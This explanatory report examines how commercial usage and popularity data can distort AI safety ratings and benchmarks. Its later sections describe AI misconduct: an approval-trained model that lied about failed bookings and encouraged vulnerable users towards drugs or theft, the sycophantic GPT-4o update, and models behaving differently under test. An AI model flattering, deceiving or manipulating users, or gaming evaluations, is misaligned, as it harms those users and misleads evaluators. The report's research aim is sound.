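# Keeping commercial usage and popularity data out of AI safety ratings and benchmark scores

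## What are safety ratings and usage data, and why keep them apart?

An AI safety rating is a published score, grade or rank for how safely an AI system behaves. Most ratings draw on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark combines a dataset, such as a list of dangerous requests, with a metric, such as the share of them the system refuses. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) takes this standard definition from Raji and colleagues (2021). A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by their scores. Usage data are records of how, and how much, people use a system: its customers, their sessions, the time they spend, their votes and the logs of their conversations.

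Most benchmarks give higher scores to more capable models, but safety benchmarks measure the potential to do harm, which often grows with ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-5 writes better and knows more than GPT-2, but it may deserve the worse safety score because it can help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 cannot.

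### Who relies on ratings

Engineers use benchmark results to compare versions of a system while they build it, and buyers use them to choose a model. Operators and regulators use them to judge whether a model is ready for release, and researchers use them to learn what it can do. Branford and Kraft take this list from Bordes and colleagues and add journalists to it. The press carries safety ratings to people who don't read technical reports. In July 2026, for example, AFP reported in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* that Anthropic had come top of a twice-yearly safety ranking.

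Few people who read safety ratings can check them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the qualities being scored to a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality buyers cannot assess for themselves. A firm that buys a chatbot for its staff can see within a week whether the answers are useful, but it cannot see how the chatbot would treat a suicidal employee or a persistent attacker until one uses it. Regulators can check little more, since they too work from public scores, incident reports and press coverage. A distorted rating may therefore go unnoticed for a long time by the people who depend on it.

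### How a rater makes a rating

Safety ratings differ a good deal in form, but their makers follow much the same steps. They choose the harms to cover, the systems to test and the prompts to send. They collect and judge the responses, then weight the results and add them up. Finally, they publish the ratings and later correct any errors they find. HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers released in 2024, is old but shows most of these steps clearly.

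*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tests 24 prominent language models for violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. These harms come from a taxonomy based on AI developers' own acceptable-use policies, so the companies being tested indirectly shaped the list. Choosing prominent models is sensible when a rater cannot test every model, but this choice is also the earliest point at which popularity can enter the rating process.

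The prompts came from five existing benchmarks of very unequal size:

- 58,492 questions on social bias
- 38,961 attacks from red-teaming, the practice of provoking bad behaviour on purpose
- 450 safe and unsafe prompts that also catch needless refusals
- 321 unsafe prompts for testing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards
- 100 plainly unsafe requests

The shares of different kinds of task among the prompts make up the task mix.

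Problems can also arise when testers collect a model's responses. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model without the tester knowing, and that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The network, which brings together government bodies from ten members, wrote its guidance mainly for tests of ability, but both problems also apply to safety tests.

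Another language model then scores the replies in four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks. The network advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, though humans do not always agree on what is harmful. One benchmark developer told Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in conversations about mental health.

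A rater who wants a single number must then weight the measurements and add them into a composite score. There is no neutral way to do this. If a rater pooled every item in the five HELM Safety benchmarks, the bias questions would make up nearly 60% of the total and the 100 plainly unsafe requests about 0.1%. Weighting the benchmarks equally would give each one 20%, so the same responses could produce two different rankings. The rater must also decide how much severity should count, which most benchmark makers do not do. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely on pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of harm.

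Some raters avoid much of the weighting problem by publishing results separately. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which held 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. Its November report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives a 1.4% chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse, a 2.9% chance for biological misuse, and a 0.8% rate of cheating on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also publishes a log of changes and a way to report errors, which too few developers do. Of the five benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updated his benchmark after publication.

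### Who rates in 2026

Expert panels, such as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, read and grade evidence about companies. Test-based indexes, including HELM Safety, Gray Swan's tracker, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index and AILuminate, run the same tests on many systems and compare the results. Crowd platforms such as Arena, formerly LMArena, rank models by users' votes. Companies test their own systems and decide how much of the results to report. Government institutes run or commission their own tests. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, July 2026) describes one such programme, which consists of independent evaluations on unseen data.

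Some of this work is much easier for outsiders to check than the rest. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for earlier results on their five benchmarks and found none for 13 of the 24 models, from either the developers or the benchmarks' creators. Governments can disclose just as little. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

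The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-documented panel rating. The Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies, not individual systems, on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, risk assessment, governance and plans for existential safety. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided what mattered most within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades into domain scores, and the domain scores into an overall score on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0.

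| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

None of the 37 indicators counts customers or votes, so a company could not raise its grade just by winning votes. Users' votes did affect which companies were graded, because the institute chose companies partly by their place on Arena's leaderboard of 11 April 2026, which it treated as a sign of capability. It also considered their continued investment and their region. A company with a dangerous system and few votes could therefore go ungraded.

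### Usage data and other commercial inputs

Usage data come in several kinds, which bear on safety very differently. Popularity figures measure market share or the number of users, downloads or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They don't show how the system behaved. Engagement data measure how long people stay and how often they return. A preference vote records which of two answers a user thought was better, but the user isn't asked which is safer. Conversation logs, which contain the actual exchanges, are the most useful of these for finding harm. They are also the hardest for outsiders to get, because the companies being tested usually own them.

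All of these are commercial inputs, a wider term for anything a rating takes from companies with a stake in the result. Model access, test material, expert advice and money also belong here. Money is a separate problem from usage data, since a rater can be funded entirely by company grants without ever seeing a customer count, or take no money and still include downloads in its formula. Customer relationships, meaning those with the rater's own clients rather than the AI system's users, are a separate problem too. An evaluator that sells services to a developer has a reason to keep that developer happy whatever the usage figures are. Dave and colleagues list both payment and the sale of services as sources of conflict. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute also asks companies about their financial and commercial ties to the evaluators who test their systems.

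### The case for separation

Usage data shows what people want, while a safety rating measures harm, much of which falls on people who are not the customer. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a convincing scam letter and gets one is a satisfied user. He comes back, adds to the session count, and votes for the model if asked, but the pensioner who receives the letter is missing from the data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a similar gap in evaluation generally, where the communities that AI affects are largely absent from the evaluations that justify its use.

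Demand is also an unreliable guide to the customer's own safety. The Future of Life Institute points to a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. If the allegations are right, some of those conversations may well have appeared as strong engagement in usage data.

Buyers consult safety ratings because they cannot judge safety themselves. If popularity raises a product's rating, they are relying on the guesses of earlier buyers, presented as a safety assessment, and their own purchases then raise the rating further.

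Raters have two basic defences against commercial influence on scores. A separation rule keeps people or data from an organisation's commercial side away from its scoring. In an invariance test, raters change the usage data, hold all test results fixed, and check whether every score stays the same.

### The objection from real use

A rating that ignores real use may miss real harm. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only known risks that their makers had defined in advance, and a fixed list of prompts is a poor way to discover a harm that nobody foresaw. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks bear little resemblance to how people use these systems, so decision-makers have to reinterpret abstract scores for their own setting. The industry developers who spoke to Li and colleagues did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations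 and relied instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. This evidence is weak because it comes from five interviews, arranged mostly through the researchers' own networks. However, the Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that its own Index probably understates the true scope of harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

Exposure, the number of people or sessions a system reaches, also matters because it determines how often a system with a given failure rate can do harm. A system that fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations will fail about once every 100 days if it holds 1,000 conversations a day, and 1,000 times a day if it holds 100 million. Both systems are equally safe per conversation, but a regulator would be foolish to treat them alike when their exposure differs so much.

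Yu and colleagues propose to bring some of this into the score. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations in the WildChat dataset, and hate or toxicity requests made up 0.14%. Combining these figures gives an estimated 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hate or toxicity requests per 100,000 conversations, a larger relative difference than the refusal rates suggest. The estimate depends on how typical WildChat's users are. It also needs a separate weight for severity, as Yu and colleagues recommend, because requests for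 help with nerve gas are so rare that they would otherwise barely affect the total.

A rating with these weights would fail a strict invariance test because new conversation logs would change the scores even if every test result stayed the same. But if the rater applied the same weights to every system, no company could improve its score merely by gaining customers.

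## By what routes can popularity change a safety score?

Popularity can change a safety score even when the rater applies one formula to every system. It can enter through the formula, through the sessions or incidents that the rater counts, or through earlier decisions about what to test. The examples below use imaginary systems A, B and C.

### A popularity term in the formula

The most direct route is a composite score with popularity as one of its components. Let λ be the weight that a rater gives to popularity, between 0 and 1, with both components on a scale from 0 to 100:

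S = (1 − λ) · safety + λ · popularity

Suppose A scores 80 for safety and 20 for popularity, while B scores 70 and 90. A's composite is then 80 − 60λ and B's is 70 + 20λ. They tie at λ = 0.125, and with any larger weight B ranks first despite its worse safety results. In general the ranking flips at

λ = safety gap / (safety gap + popularity gap)

which here is 10 / (10 + 70). If A led by only one point on safety and the popularity gap stayed the same, a weight of 1.5% would be enough to put B on top.

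The result also depends on how the rater converts user counts into points. If the market leader has 100 million users and a rival has 1 million, a linear scale gives the rival 1 point out of 100, while a logarithmic scale that starts at one user gives it 75.

Some published scores include a popularity term. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a trust score for skills, the add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. The score is a weighted sum of four signals: who wrote the skill, what an analysis of its code found, its record of past vulnerabilities, and a "community" signal that includes its usage count. A new skill with no usage gets 0 for community. If that signal has weight w, the skill cannot score above 1 − w until people use it, even with perfect marks on everything else.

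Years of use by many people without complaint is some evidence that software is safe, but only from harms that users notice and report. A high usage count can also have causes other than safety. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) treats downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as a sign that the community trusts a model, but warns that automated pipelines can inflate them. It also finds that most of the most downloaded models have under 3 billion parameters, and suggests this is because small models take few resources to try.

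A popularity term raises the scores of established systems and lowers those of new ones. If the rater publishes the components, an outsider can easily detect the term even when its weight, λ, is secret. For example, if A's published composite is 74, λ must be 0.1. If the rater publishes only the composite, the main clue is a score that changes without a new test.

### Task mix

Popularity can also distort a score that has no popularity term if the rater measures each system on its own users' sessions. People use different systems for different tasks, and some tasks go wrong more often than others.

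| System | Failures, general tasks | Failures, debugging | Debugging share of traffic | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 80% | 8.4% |
| B | 3% | 12% | 20% | 4.8% |

A is safer than B at both kinds of task, but its overall failure rate is nearly twice as high because programmers use it for so much of the riskier work. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A's popularity with programmers lowers its rating, and a system that people used mostly for less risky tasks would get a better rating.

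Real task mixes differ by about this much. *State of AI* (2026) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many companies. In late 2025, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens that Anthropic's Claude models processed there. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, and coding made up about 18% of Google's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), whose data run to October 2026, shows that programming is still the largest use on the marketplace, at half of all classified tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so these shares don't describe the general public, but they show how much two companies' sessions can differ.

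A company's mix of uses can also change quickly. Programming often exceeded 80% of xAI's tokens on OpenRouter until late November 2025, when the mix broadened as consumer apps began to offer xAI's model for free. If a similar giveaway cut A's debugging share from 80% to 40%, A's overall failure rate would fall from 8.4% to 5.2% without any change to the model.

The usual remedy is direct standardisation. The rater measures the failure rate within each kind of task, then applies the same reference mix to every system. If π is the reference share of debugging,

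standardised rate = (1 − π) · general failure rate + π · debugging failure rate

On an equal mix, A's rate is 6% and B's is 7.5%. A's overall rate is lower whatever value of π the rater picks, because A has the lower rate in both categories. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) applies the same formula to tests of robot-control models. It takes the reference mix from the benchmarks' lists of tasks, so the weights are the same for every model and don't depend on how many trials of each type the testers ran.

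The choice of π does matter when neither system is better at everything. Suppose C fails 1% of general tasks and 14% of debugging tasks. C beats A if debugging makes up less than 20% of the reference mix, and loses if it makes up more. A rater who sets the mix after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner. Taking the mix from market-wide traffic doesn't fully solve this, because the customers of the largest systems then have the most influence on the mix.

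Testing every system on the same mix of cases does not guarantee a fair comparison for every metric. AUROC, a common measure for detectors, is the probability that a method gives a higher warning score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalyses 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, on 11,019 questions from four tasks. In 238 pairs of methods, one method won both overall and within every task, yet in 62 of those pairs it lost under some other mixture of the tasks. This can happen because a pooled AUROC also compares bad cases from one task with good cases from another, so it is not an average of the results for each task. Raters who use AUROC to score safety monitors could run into the same problem.

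An outsider can detect and correct the distortion with failure rates and session counts for each kind of task, but not with a single overall rate. The categories also have to be narrow enough to separate easy bugs from hard ones, because A's users may bring it harder bugs than B's users do. But *Correction and Corruption* (2026), a study of how language models fix and introduce errors, notes that narrower categories leave fewer observations in each. A system with few users soon has too few sessions in each category.

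### Unequal precision

A system with few users has a short record, which is weak evidence of safety. If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. It is therefore about 1% after 300 sessions without a failure and about 0.001% after 300,000. Two equally safe systems can have very different upper bounds because one has been used more.

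In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this rule, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to AI safety tests. A model that does no harm on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. A model that does harm once in every 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of doing none on a 520-prompt test.

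Whether a short record helps or hurts a system depends on how the rater treats uncertainty. Suppose two systems both fail on average once in 1,000 sessions, but the first has 300 sessions on record and the second has 30,000. The first has a 74% chance of showing no failures, while the second will show about 30. A rater who rewards clean records will probably favour the first. A rater who requires the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below 0.5% will pass the second, whose bound is about 0.14%, and fail the first, whose bound would be about 1% even with no failures.

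Short records also make rankings noisier. If a system's true failure rate is 5%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 sessions and 0.22 with 10,000, so systems with few users will tend to land near the top or bottom of a table by luck. Luck affects rankings even when every system takes the same test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 14 benchmarks of ability and answer quality in *SOTA or Luck?* and estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high, because the model in first place had usually benefited from luck as well as ability.

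A large number of sessions can be less informative than it looks. The 3/n rule assumes that sessions are independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same user. If 300 people have 100 sessions each and ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 sessions are equivalent to only about 2,750 independent ones. Kaur applies the correction to test prompts written from shared templates and calls it a first approximation. The bound also holds only for the kind of session in the sample, so a million coding sessions without a failure provide very little evidence about how a system treats a teenager in distress.

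Anyone can calculate the bound if the rater publishes the numbers of sessions and failures, but companies rarely publish both. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one measure with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

A rater can keep popularity from affecting a score by giving every system the same number of test prompts, but this gets expensive for rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a rater needs about 300,000 prompts to keep the chance of missing it below 5%. Logs from a popular system already contain that many sessions, so raters may be tempted to use them.

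### Incident counts

Some ratings, including the *AI Safety Index*, use records of real harm as well as tests. The number of incidents on record is roughly

reported incidents = sessions × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose system A handles 100 million sessions and has one dangerous failure per million sessions, and 5% of those failures are recorded in an incident database. System B handles 1 million sessions and has ten dangerous failures per million, and 2% of those are recorded. On average, A would have five recorded incidents and B would have 0.2. B's rate of dangerous failures is ten times A's, but there is an 82% chance that B has no recorded incidents.

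Industry-wide totals have the same weakness. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and describes this as documented harm more than doubling. Worse systems, wider use or more diligent reporting could each have caused the increase, and the counts alone don't show how much each contributed.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate use from failure rate for one serious harm. They estimated that conversations in the United States in which someone sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so total harm grew even though the failure rate fell from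 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because the researchers had to apply OpenAI's published numbers to every company's chatbots. In their uncertainty model, only 59% of the weight was on the conclusion that use had grown while the failure rate had fallen.

Their search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, also shows how easily one document can dominate a count. They found two cases of this harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries produced almost all of the increase, and one came from OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A company that publishes such a number can end up with a far worse count than one that doesn't.

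Press attention probably lowers the safety scores of famous companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found that AI companies report fewer than 2% of incidents, so the rest depend on someone else noticing them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events.

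Self-driving cars offer a rare way to check press-based incident counts, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the press-based AI Incident Database. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. California also publishes the miles driven. Incidents per mile declined while the press-based count stayed flat, but the decline was not statistically significant. A real decline would suggest that growth in driving had hidden an improvement in safety.

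Attention can also fade as a technology becomes ordinary. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), coverage rises as AI draws public interest and falls as individual failures stop being news, but under-reporting is much the larger effect. If so, a popular system's count of reported failures could fall even while its actual failures increase.

Raters can account for how widely a system is used by dividing its incidents by a measure of use. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) adjusts attack counts with a weight built from software installs, model downloads and similar figures. Adjusting for use is fairer than using a raw count, but it makes a popularity figure part of the score. If a rater simply divided incidents by downloads, a company could halve its apparent incident rate by doubling its downloads with automated requests.

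Outsiders can easily see when a rating uses raw counts, because the main databases are public. They usually can't correct the rating, because the companies hold the session numbers.

### Which systems and harms get tested

Popularity can also affect ratings before testing starts by influencing which models or companies are rated, as it did for HELM Safety and the *AI Safety Index*, respectively. Cautious buyers may then treat a little-known system's lack of a score as a bad score.

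Among systems that are tested, testers tend to find more faults in those that get more attention. Suppose a trick breaks a model's safeguards once in 500 attempts on average. Fifty attempts have about a 10% chance of revealing the weakness, and 2,000 attempts have about a 98% chance. If a rating records whether anyone has ever broken a system, a popular system will look worse than an equally weak one that few people have attacked.

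The bias reverses when a developer can run many tests and choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tests ten equally safe versions of a model on 500 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 5%. By chance alone, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 3.5%. Branford and Kraft cite Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Money matters more here than popularity itself, but a company with many customers can usually afford more versions and more tests.

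Customers' worries can influence which harms a rater covers. Suppose model A leaks private data in 2% of tests and helps with scams in 12%, while model B does each in 4%. Business customers worry about leaks, so a rater who listens only to them will test only for leaks and rank A first. If the rater tested for both harms and weighted them equally, B would rank first, with an average failure rate of 4% to A's 7%.

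A rater who took its list of harms from commercial concerns would probably miss many harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies had described in filings to the US securities regulator, where the test for inclusion is what a reasonable investor would want to know. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem or democratic processes. This evidence is indirect because it comes from investor disclosures rather than benchmarks.

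A benchmark's own popularity can affect a safety score by influencing which tests a rater includes. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which describes a language model, chose its tests from a pool of 44, partly by counting how many of 24 other model reports used each one. It argues that a benchmark nobody else reports can't support comparisons with published results. It also warns that selecting by popularity alone produces a collection of tests that are too small, too easy or nearly identical, so it measured reliability and overlap as well and kept 23. A safety rater who selected by popularity alone could easily leave out a harm that only an obscure benchmark covers.

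*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and concluded that commercial and competitive pressures fundamentally shape benchmarking, often taking priority over wider social concerns. It is hard to measure how much of this comes from popularity. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), which examines why some safety benchmarks become widely used, relied on citations and GitHub stars as proxies because no central record shows who uses which benchmark.

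Outsiders can check a published list of systems and harms for gaps, but they rarely learn what the rater considered and left out, or how many unpublished tests a company ran. An invariance test won't reveal these omissions either, because popularity has already affected which test results exist.

### The loop between ratings and adoption

A good rating can bring a system more users, whose conversations give the developer more data that can help the system score better next time. Branford and Kraft argue that models that win benchmarks gain downloads and trust, and that benchmark results guide which models people use and which data developers add in training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies with proprietary models received between 54.3% and 70.1% of the data from users' votes on Arena.

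How much this matters depends on the strength of the loop. Let r be the lead, in points, that a one-point lead produces at the next rating through the users and data it attracts. Suppose A and B are equally safe, but A gets a one-point lead by luck. If r is 0.3, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points at the next rating and 0.09 at the one after. If r is 1.2, the lead grows to 1.2 points, then 1.44, then 1.73.

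Leads of this size are often due to luck. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test on which two models were then tied for first at 79.2%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

None of these studies measures r, and some evidence suggests that the link from ratings to users is weak. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. Most deeply distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and they relied mainly on colleagues when choosing a model. Eight researchers can't represent the whole market, and a company's purchasing department may have no such colleagues to ask.

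Habit also slows the loop. *State of AI* found that about 40% of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among those who joined later. It suggests they stayed because these models were the first to handle their particular work. A rival that earns a better rating may not attract these users, but a system that gains them early, perhaps helped by a lucky score, may continue to receive their data for a long time.

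The loop usually favours systems that are already ahead, though their higher scores are not always wrong. If a developer uses conversation logs to find and fix dangerous behaviour, the system becomes safer and should score better. This is still unfair to newcomers, who have no logs to learn from. If the developer instead uses the data to please users or to prepare for familiar test questions, the score may rise without any gain in safety. Popularity can also lower a rating, because a widely used system attracts more attackers and press coverage. The lower rating can then drive users away.

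This is the hardest route for an outsider to detect. A more capable model may have both higher ratings and more users, without either affecting the other. Eriksson and colleagues point to evidence that safety benchmark scores correlate strongly with general capability, so a link between popularity and safety scores proves little. Statistical tests for gaming also have limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on benchmarks that developers were likely to have optimised for with their results on others. It found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or selective reporting, but the other benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, which made the comparison difficult.

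Near-ties are a better way to test whether a high ranking attracts users, because the two systems perform almost equally well and luck decides which one ranks first. If the winner gains more users over the following months, the ranking itself probably attracted them. An outsider can then check whether the winner also improves faster on private tests. Gains on public tests alone would suggest that the developer had tuned the system to those tests.

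## Do the answers users like turn out to be the safe ones?

Users' approval is an unreliable guide to safety. People often rate flattery above honest criticism, and they dislike refusals even when the request was dangerous. But they also mark down false answers and object to needless refusals, so their ratings are still somewhat useful.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the update had also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

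OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

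Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Automated tests of its behaviour also generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a model that flatters ordinary users can pass those easily. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

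Over the next two days the company watched how people used the new version and what they said about it. In response to what it saw, it changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions.

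This is one company's account of one mistake, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failure. OpenAI was also watching user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to reverse the update. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a reply, and a company can learn much more by reading users' complaints.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of the problem in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model at first behaved well in nearly all of the test situations, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging simulated therapy patients to take drugs or steal if they wanted to hear that.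 It also learned to tell customers that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because customers gave bad ratings when it admitted the error.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy patients reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these patients from their background information and encouraged them, while behaving properly with the other 98%.

An average approval score can hide this kind of targeting, or even rise because of it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and only 40% of them approve of its replies, because it won't encourage their drug use. Among the other users, 80% approve, so overall approval is 79.2%. If the chatbot starts to encourage the vulnerable users' drug use and their approval rises to 90%, overall approval rises to 80.2%, even though the chatbot is now harming 2% of its users.

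Williams and colleagues tried two obvious defences, and both worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and the added safety data sometimes improved the scores. Fixed test prompts may lack the cues that identify a vulnerable user, so a rater who excludes all usage data could give such a model a good safety rating.

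These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers wrote some of them to be gullible. The targeting also appeared with other cues, and harmful behaviour emerged in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but they don't measure how often it occurs in commercial products.

### How people rate flattering advice

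Experiments confirm that people like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

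The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. In the live chats, those who got the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, so many apparently didn't recognise the flattery.

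However, the critical chatbot was harsh. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues explain that they told it to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have behaved well in their real conflicts and so had good reason to give that chatbot a low rating. The experiments also had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

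*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) added a neutral option. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

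Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used standing instructions to make one objective and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and also tested a default version with no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the more sycophantic of the other two 8.7%.

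Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 people use one to improve their emails. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other, and rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. Even so, a leaderboard based on these ratings would put the most accurate version last and could not distinguish the default from a version that nearly always gave in to pressure.

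### How refusals fare in votes

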